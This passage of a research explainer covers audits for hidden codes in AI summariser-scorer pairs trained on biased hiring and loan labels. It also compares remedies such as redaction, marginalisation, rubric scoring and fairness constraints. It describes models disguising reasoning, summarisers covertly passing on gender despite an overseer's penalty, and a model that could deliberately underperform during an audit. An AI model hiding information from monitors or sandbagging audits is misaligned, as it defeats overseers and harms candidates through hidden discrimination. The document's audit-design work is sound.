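The sentinel lacked the same number of private words in the rows with gaps of 0.29 and 0.70, so an auditor has to measure what a sentinel can read and can't infer it from what the sentinel has been taught. The models were given these vocabularies in their prompts and did not invent them.

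In a third experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write reasoning in a disguised form and tested whether other models could recover a secret detail from it. After 5,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.10 with the ordinary GPT-4.1 as sentinel and 0.65 with GPT-5. They found that GPT-5 often returned an empty answer, possibly because its safety training discouraged it from processing such text. The measure does not distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand, so the larger gap does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 was worse at reading the text.

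The normalised gap can also mislead when the receiver gains little. After 6,000 examples, the trained model recovered the secret only 24% of the time, down from 87%, and its gap with GPT-5 fell from 56 points to 24. Yet the normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1.00, which looks like better hiding. An auditor should report both the normalised gap and the gap in points.

The same text can be a code for one purpose but not for another. On the maths problems, the researchers disguised the words in the sentinel's copy but left the numbers readable. The gap was less than 1 point when the task was to solve the problem, but 45 points when it was to detect planted sentences about being evaluated. Similarly, two readers in screening could agree on who is qualified while only one of them could tell men from women.

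Giving the sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap in the coin-flip task. A model trained to rewrite the text in plainer terms also reduced it, cutting the normalised gap from 0.93 to 0.06. The receiver's gain stayed at 51 points, so the rewriting had kept the information, while the sentinel's gain rose from 4 points to 48 because it could now read the text.

### The same kind of signal with two sentinels

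The loan experiment described earlier comes closest to screening. Its summaries took a more favourable tone for applicants of one nationality. The trained model and the untrained sentinel predicted the loan decisions equally well from these summaries, but the sentinel gained more because it started from a lower accuracy, which made the normalised gap −1.00. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the tone was an open signal, not a hidden code. The decisions still depended on nationality, so a gap of zero or less is not evidence of fairness.

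The same summaries must have contained information about nationality, even though the two models failed to infer it (44% and 46% accuracy). Nationality and the correct decision always coincided in these data, so the models, which predicted 88% of the decisions, could also have named 88% of the nationalities if they had been given the nationality that went with each decision. They presumably lacked that fact, which a classifier trained on labelled examples would have learned.

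In separate tests, Anwar and colleagues planted six signals of nationality in loan summaries. A model trained to read the signals was right every time. The sentinel had learned to make loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries and was right on 68% of new ones, close to the 70% achievable from the applicants' finances. The gaps between the two models ranged from 27 to 52 points.

The largest gap, 52 points, was partly an error. The sentinel had never processed summaries in that style and was right only 48% of the time. When it first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

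One of the six signals was a favourable or unfavourable description of the same facts, much like the tone in the main loan experiment. Here the sentinel was right only 72% of the time, and the gap was 28 points. Anwar and colleagues count this as a correct detection of a code, although they had classed a similar signal as open. A person would notice the tone in both cases, but the sentinels were trained differently, which probably explains the difference. One had learned to decide from income and expenses, in summaries whose tone predicted nothing, while the other had no such training and followed the tone.

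Researchers planted all six signals, and signals that emerge from rewards may be fainter and less regular. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Anwar and colleagues add that a model aware of the audit could deliberately underperform as the receiver, which would shrink the gap.

They also prove that a gap that is zero in an audit can become positive when the readers are given one more fact. An auditor of a screening system should therefore give both readers everything the scorer will have when the system is in use, including the job description.

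### Controls for a screening experiment

The older way to detect steganography is to compare a suspicious text with texts known to contain no hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues reject this method for reasoning traces because nobody knows which traces are free of hidden messages. A screening experiment has an advantage because the investigator can generate comparison summaries with a model that has had no incentive to hide information.

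**Fair labels.** The investigator trains one pair of models on biased labels and another on fair labels for the same applications. This requires labels with a known bias added, as in the admissions study. If gender becomes equally easy to recover from both sets of summaries, the biased labels did not cause the change. If it becomes easier to recover only with biased labels, and more so as the bias grows, those labels probably caused the change. The investigator could also train a third pair on labels that favour women. Its ratings should then favour women, which would rule out a preference the models had before training as the cause.

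Summaries from an untrained summariser provide the baseline. If the trained summariser leaks no more information about gender than the untrained one, it has not learned to pass gender on.

To test for a hidden code, the investigator freezes the untrained summariser and trains only the scorer on the biased labels. Suppose the summariser and scorer reach 90% when trained together. If the scorer trained alone also reaches 90%, the untrained summariser's output already leaked the protected attribute, and the scorer only learned to use it. If the scorer trained alone reaches 86%, the other 4 points depend on changes in the summaries.

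This scorer also makes a good sentinel because it is as capable as the pair's scorer and has learned the same recruiter's habits, but has never seen the trained summariser's wording. If it reaches 90% on the new summaries, the summariser has learned a signal that other readers can use. If it stays at 86%, there may be a hidden code. If it drops below 85%, it probably handles the new style poorly, as the sentinel did in the loan tests.

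A scorer from a second jointly trained pair would avoid most of that confusion, because its summariser went through the same training. If each scorer reaches 90% with its own summariser and only 86% with the other pair's, the two pairs have developed different conventions. If each scorer does equally well with either summariser, the signal is either open or one that models of this kind tend to learn.

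Researchers can instead freeze the scorer, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their decision-maker. A frozen scorer can't learn a new code, so any signal that still works does so without coordination.

**A fresh classifier for gender.** A new classifier, trained on the finished summaries and the candidates' recorded gender, can detect a signal that every sentinel missed. It should also receive each candidate's qualifications, in case the summariser describes qualified women as if they were unqualified. In the worked example, a classifier given only those summaries could predict gender correctly 75% of the time. Given the qualifications too, it would be right about every qualified candidate. If the classifier does much better than the sentinel, the summaries contain gender in a form that a model has to learn from examples.

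A swap test changes the gender cues in an application and checks whether the ratings change. If the classifier recovers gender from the summaries but the ratings stay the same, the scorer either doesn't use that information or uses it only through details the swap left unchanged. If the ratings change but the classifier can't recover gender, the classifier has probably missed something. The investigator can then replace suspected words in the finished summary with neutral ones. If this removes the difference in ratings, those words carried the signal.

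The swap test can't separate the three main explanations, but together the controls can.

| Result | The leak was there before training | The summariser learned an open signal | The pair learned a hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classifier, after training compared with before | About the same | Better | Better, given enough examples |
| Scorer trained alone, compared with the pair | Agrees with the labels about as often | Agrees less often | Agrees less often |
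| The same scorer as sentinel for the trained summaries | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Clear gap |
| Gender in summaries after training on fair labels | As recoverable as with biased labels | Less recoverable | Less recoverable |
| Swap test on the application | Ratings may change | Ratings change | Ratings change |

Real results could be mixed, as in the example with both the college and the word preference, and they could change during training. Anwar and colleagues interpret Farquhar and colleagues' results as showing an open signal that was later replaced by a private one, so an investigator should repeat the measurements at several points in training.

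These controls still don't show whether the overseer's penalty caused the hiding. Testing that requires another pair, trained on the same biased labels without the penalty. If its summaries state gender explicitly, the penalty probably caused the hiding. If they convey gender just as indirectly, as they did when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the summariser already tended to leave the attribute unstated.

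## What removes the incentive and what only removes the words

An employer that finds a leak can change the text, the way a model represents the text, the labels or the training objective. Isley and colleagues used the admissions applications whose scores they had shifted in men's favour to test several changes to the text and its representation. They compared the resulting models on the swap test, on the share of women among the top 20% of applicants, and on those applicants' true scores.

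### Redacted applications

Redaction removes signs of gender from an application before a model reads it. Isley and colleagues replaced "he" with "they", for example, and put a placeholder where the applicant's name had been. If T(x, g) is application x rewritten to suggest gender g, a redaction ρ should satisfy

ρ(T(x, male)) = ρ(T(x, female)) = ρ(x)

A model that reads only redacted text always passes this swap test, however biased the labels were, because redaction makes the male and female versions identical. The test can therefore show whether the redaction was thorough, but not whether the model is fair.

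Models trained on the redacted files still predicted applicants' gender with an AUC of 0.812, close to the 0.82 for IT résumés without names, gendered words or hobbies. Isley and colleagues had not removed interests and subjects such as ballet and nursing, and the embeddings also captured subtler patterns.

A rough calculation shows how much label bias could still affect predicted scores after redaction. The best prediction of a biased score contains the term 2bπ, where b is men's average advantage and π is the inferred probability that the applicant is a man. Suppose half the applicants are men and the classifier's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.812, π then averages about 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. At b = 1, the labels' bias would put men's predicted scores about 0.6 points above women's on average, even though the swap test would show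 no bias. Without redaction, the same calculation gives a gap of about 1.8 points.

Even incomplete redaction therefore has some value. Ceccon and colleagues found support for this in experiments on tabular data. They measured the equal-opportunity gap, which is how much more often a model accepts truly positive cases from the advantaged group than from the disadvantaged one. In census data on income, where other features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93, flipping 20% of women's positive labels raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. In employment data, where the features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.68, the same amount of flipping left the gap at 0.05. As they removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute one by one, flipped labels did less and less harm.

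### Cancelling gender in the representation

Orthogonalisation changes the representation instead of the text. It aims for a representation R that is statistically independent of gender G, and adversarial training is a closely related way to pursue the same goal. Any decision based only on such a representation is also independent of gender, so

Pr(G = g | admitted) = Pr(G = g)

Independence requires that women get half of the places if they are half of the applicants, even if they are better qualified. Suppose 100 men and 100 women compete for 100 places, and 40 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. Each group gets 50 places, so ten unqualified men displace ten qualified women. Because of this flaw, Isley and colleagues did not test orthogonalised models. They add that the method might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

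Marginalisation leaves the representation alone and averages the model's predictions for the male and female versions of each application:

h_T(x) = w × h(T(x, male)) + (1 − w) × h(T(x, female))

Here h is the original model and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Both versions of an application now get the same score, so this method also passes the swap test by construction.

In the admissions data, marginalised models generally did better than the other alternatives to a rubric. One likely reason is that a model trained on the full text can learn the labels' bias as an effect of names and pronouns, which the averaging then cancels. A model trained on redacted text can only learn that bias through other predictors of gender, such as ballet, and no later step removes it.

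But the marginalised models, which average each applicant's score over gender, admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric models, and their admitted class was academically weaker. The original model's 0.67-point preference for women apparently reflected, in part, academic strengths that the embeddings captured poorly. With equal weights, averaging takes about a third of a point from each woman and gives about the same to each man, so it removes some of the credit women had received for real achievements.

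### Scoring against 396 criteria

Redaction, orthogonalisation and marginalisation start with everything in the file and try to take gender out. Isley and colleagues propose starting with nothing and adding only what experts consider relevant. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to define 396 measures:

- 14 of essay quality, such as clarity and whether the essay answers the question
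- 8 of work history, such as seniority and time in different sectors
- 39 of the recommendation letters, such as the strength of the endorsement
- 335 of academic record, such as grades in calculus or microeconomics

Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on these measures. The scores, together called a "rubric embedding", replaced the black-box embedding as input to the regression.

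At every level of b, the rubric models showed almost no bias in the swap test and selected the most gender-balanced groups, with the highest true scores. The share of women stayed stable even when the labels strongly favoured men, whereas it fell sharply with the black-box embeddings. The methods ranked the same when Isley and colleagues judged the admitted class by grades and by standardised test scores instead of the officers' ratings.

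The "kitchen sink" model, which added the black-box embeddings back to the rubric scores, predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric model did but predicted the true scores less accurately.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain how this can happen. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the biased label, X the information a simple model uses and Z some additional information. Both models predict Y′ as well as their information allows, and Ŷ is the prediction from X and Z together. If "error" means the average squared distance from the true outcome, then

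error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X,Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ,Y|X)]

The difference between the two variance terms is the improvement in predicting the biased label. It is never negative, and it adds to the larger model's error because any change in the predictions that doesn't follow the truth makes them less accurate. The covariance term measures how closely the changes follow the truth among people with the same X. Adding Z helps only if twice this covariance exceeds the improvement in predicting the biased label.

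In the worked example with v = 0.6, X is qualification, Z is gender and the true outcome is also qualification. Knowing gender lowers the squared error against the recruiter's decisions from 0.105 to 0.060. The covariance is zero because gender adds no information about qualification once qualification is known. The squared error against actual qualification therefore rises by the same 0.045, from 0.045 to 0.090. Any reward the pair gains by passing on gender makes its ratings of candidates worse by the same amount.

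The admissions data come close to this case. The officers based their scores almost entirely on things the rubric covers, so among applicants with the same rubric scores, the black-box embeddings should add little information about the true score. The embeddings can still help predict the added bias because they reveal gender. Isley and colleagues found that the formula closely predicted the gap in squared error between the kitchen sink and rubric models.

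Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar pattern in health care, using synthetic records modelled on real ones. Their models predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for medical need. A model that used only current health identified more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases than one that also used past costs and demographic data. It also selected more Black patients, whose costs tend to be lower than those of equally sick white patients. This is stronger evidence than a simulation of bias, because the distortion came from the health system and the records included a direct measure of need.

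Extra information can even make a model rank people in the wrong order. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer of them but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore wrongly rate that person as more likely to offend. Hiring could work the same way. If Keller and Brandt had the same number of promotions from managers who favoured men, Keller would probably be the stronger candidate, but a model trained on those managers' decisions would prefer Brandt.

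More information improves predictions of the truth when labels differ from it only by random noise, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove, so none of this is a general argument for using less information. An employer can measure how gender relates to recruiters' decisions, but usually has to assume how it relates to ability. The employer may be able to collect better labels for a limited number of applicants and check which features improve predictions.

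### The limits of a rubric

Developing a good rubric takes a lot of work. Isley and colleagues studied the programme's guidelines, observed evaluations and took part in committee discussions, then resolved disagreements between human and automated scores by hand. An employer would presumably have to repeat much of this for each type of job.

The admissions test also suits the method unusually well, because staff from the office whose scores served as the truth helped write the rubric. At a company, success may depend on qualities that a full résumé reveals but that nobody thought to list in the rubric. The covariance term would then be positive, and leaving out the full text could do more harm than good.

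Biased labels can also distort the weights on legitimate criteria. In Isley and colleagues' example, women do more public service, so a model trained on labels biased against women learns to give public service too little weight. No swap test would detect this, because changing a name or pronoun doesn't alter an applicant's record of service. The stable share of women suggests that the effect was small in the admissions data, where hundreds of criteria were truly related to the score. It could be larger with a short rubric that included career breaks.

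A rubric without gender also rules out uses of gender that an employer or doctor might consider justified. Isley and colleagues mention affirmative action and medical conditions whose risk differs between groups.

### Repairing labels and constraining decisions

Another approach is to accept that the labels are biased and change how training uses them. Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness constraint can lead a model trained on biased labels to the rule that is most accurate on the true ones. The constraint, equal opportunity, requires

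Pr(accept | positive label, man) = Pr(accept | positive label, woman)

The training program checks this against the biased labels, since it has no others.

In the example with 400 applicants and v = 0.6, the scorer that agrees most often with the recruiter, at 90%, accepts all 100 men the recruiter accepted and none of the 40 women, so the constraint forbids it. The constraint allows rejecting everybody, which gives 65% agreement, and accepting every qualified candidate, which gives 85% and is the correct rule.

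The proof needs a large enough favoured group, or rejecting everybody becomes the better bargain. If r is the share of women among applicants and η is the error rate of the best rule, the condition for this type of bias is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0

With η = 0 and equal numbers of men and women, this holds for every v below 1. But if women make up 300 of the 400 applicants and v = 0.7, accepting all the qualified candidates contradicts the recruiter 105 times, while rejecting everyone contradicts him only 95 times.

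Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data, equal shares of qualified men and women, and equal error rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions and types of classifier. The most accurate classifier must still be fair and robust, and the bias must stay within certain limits.

The assumption least likely to hold in hiring is that the recruiter rejects qualified women at random. Suppose instead that he rejects exactly the 60 who took a career break, and that none of the men took one. A scorer that rejects everyone with a career break then agrees with all 400 of his decisions. It accepts all 100 men and all 40 women he accepted, so it satisfies equal opportunity when measured against his decisions, even though it rejects Keller and 59 other qualified women.

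Equalised odds adds to equal opportunity the requirement that the model accept equal shares of the men and women whom the recruiter rejected. With random rejections and v = 0.6, the correct rule accepts 60 of the 160 rejected women and none of the 100 rejected men, so equalised odds forbids it. Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates for men and women, but their counterexample involves missing applicants. In the example with 400 applicants, parity allows the correct rule because changing labels doesn't change who applied. It would also forbid the scorer that rejects applicants with career breaks. Like orthogonalisation, however, parity disadvantages whichever group is better qualified.

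Reweighting is simpler. The training program counts each accepted woman several times, so that the weighted acceptance rate for women equals the rate for men. In the example, each of the 40 accepted women counts four times, which gives 160 acceptances against 160 rejections. Among qualified women, acceptances then outnumber rejections by 160 to 60, so accepting a qualified woman earns more reward than rejecting her. Reweighting therefore corrects the decision in this example, but it only partly corrects the rating, because the rating that earns the most reward is 73 for a qualified woman and 100 for a qualified man.

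An employer could also train only on men's applications, if the labels for men are accurate and the same standard suits women. Ceccon and colleagues found that when 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were flipped, excluding that group from training narrowed the equal-opportunity gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. A model trained only on men's careers might handle a fourteen-month break badly because few of its training examples would include one.

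### Applied to the summariser and scorer

The admissions models were regressions on fixed inputs, whereas a summariser can learn to change the scorer's input. Only the last row of the table has direct experimental support, from the loan task in which Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each step separately. The other rows are inferences from the worked example and from studies of simpler models.

| Remedy | Effect on the conditions for the incentive | What can still go wrong |
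|---|---|---|
| Redact the application | Makes it harder for the summariser to infer gender | Other details still reveal it |
| Penalise recoverable gender | Extends the penalty beyond explicit mentions | The overseer misses some signals, or honest summaries lose useful facts |
| Average the ratings of both versions after training | Removes none of them | Proxies that the swap leaves unchanged still count |
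| Replace the summary with rubric scores from a frozen model | Ends the summariser's reward for helping the scorer | Biased labels distort the weights |
| Collect fairer labels | Removes the labels' dependence on gender | Gender can still substitute for missing facts |
| Reweight the labels | Removes the gain in accuracy, but not all of the gain in ratings | The weights are wrong if men and women are not equally qualified |
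| Require equal opportunity | Stops rewarding some ways of matching the labels | Selective prejudice can satisfy the constraint |
| Reward the summary separately | Ends the summariser's reward for helping the scorer | The scorer can still use accidental leaks |

Redacting the application, unlike deleting words from the finished summary, limits what the summariser can learn. With the admissions figures and the two bell curves, the largest possible reduction in squared error from passing on gender would fall from about 0.91b² to 0.29b². That would remove roughly two-thirds of the incentive, but the remainder would still reward a summariser for finding subtler clues.

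A rubric protects the screening task only if the model that fills it in is not rewarded for the scorer's success. In the admissions study, the GPT-5 models were not trained on the biased labels, so they had no incentive to shade their scores. If training rewarded the same model for helping the scorer match a prejudiced recruiter, it could learn to give men's essays a 4 for clarity and equally clear essays by women a 3. The form would contain no forbidden words, and the scores would look like ordinary judgements. An employer that uses a rubric should therefore freeze the model that fills it in, or train it only against independent human scores for each criterion.

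To enforce an equal-opportunity constraint, the training program would need each candidate's gender, but the summariser and scorer would not. The program would compare acceptance rates over many candidates and reject any policy that violated the constraint. With random rejections and v = 0.6, passing on gender could no longer raise the reward above 0.85, the reward for omitting it. But if the recruiter rejected candidates with career breaks, a summariser that always mentioned those breaks could raise the reward from 0.85 to 1.00 without violating the constraint or using a forbidden word.
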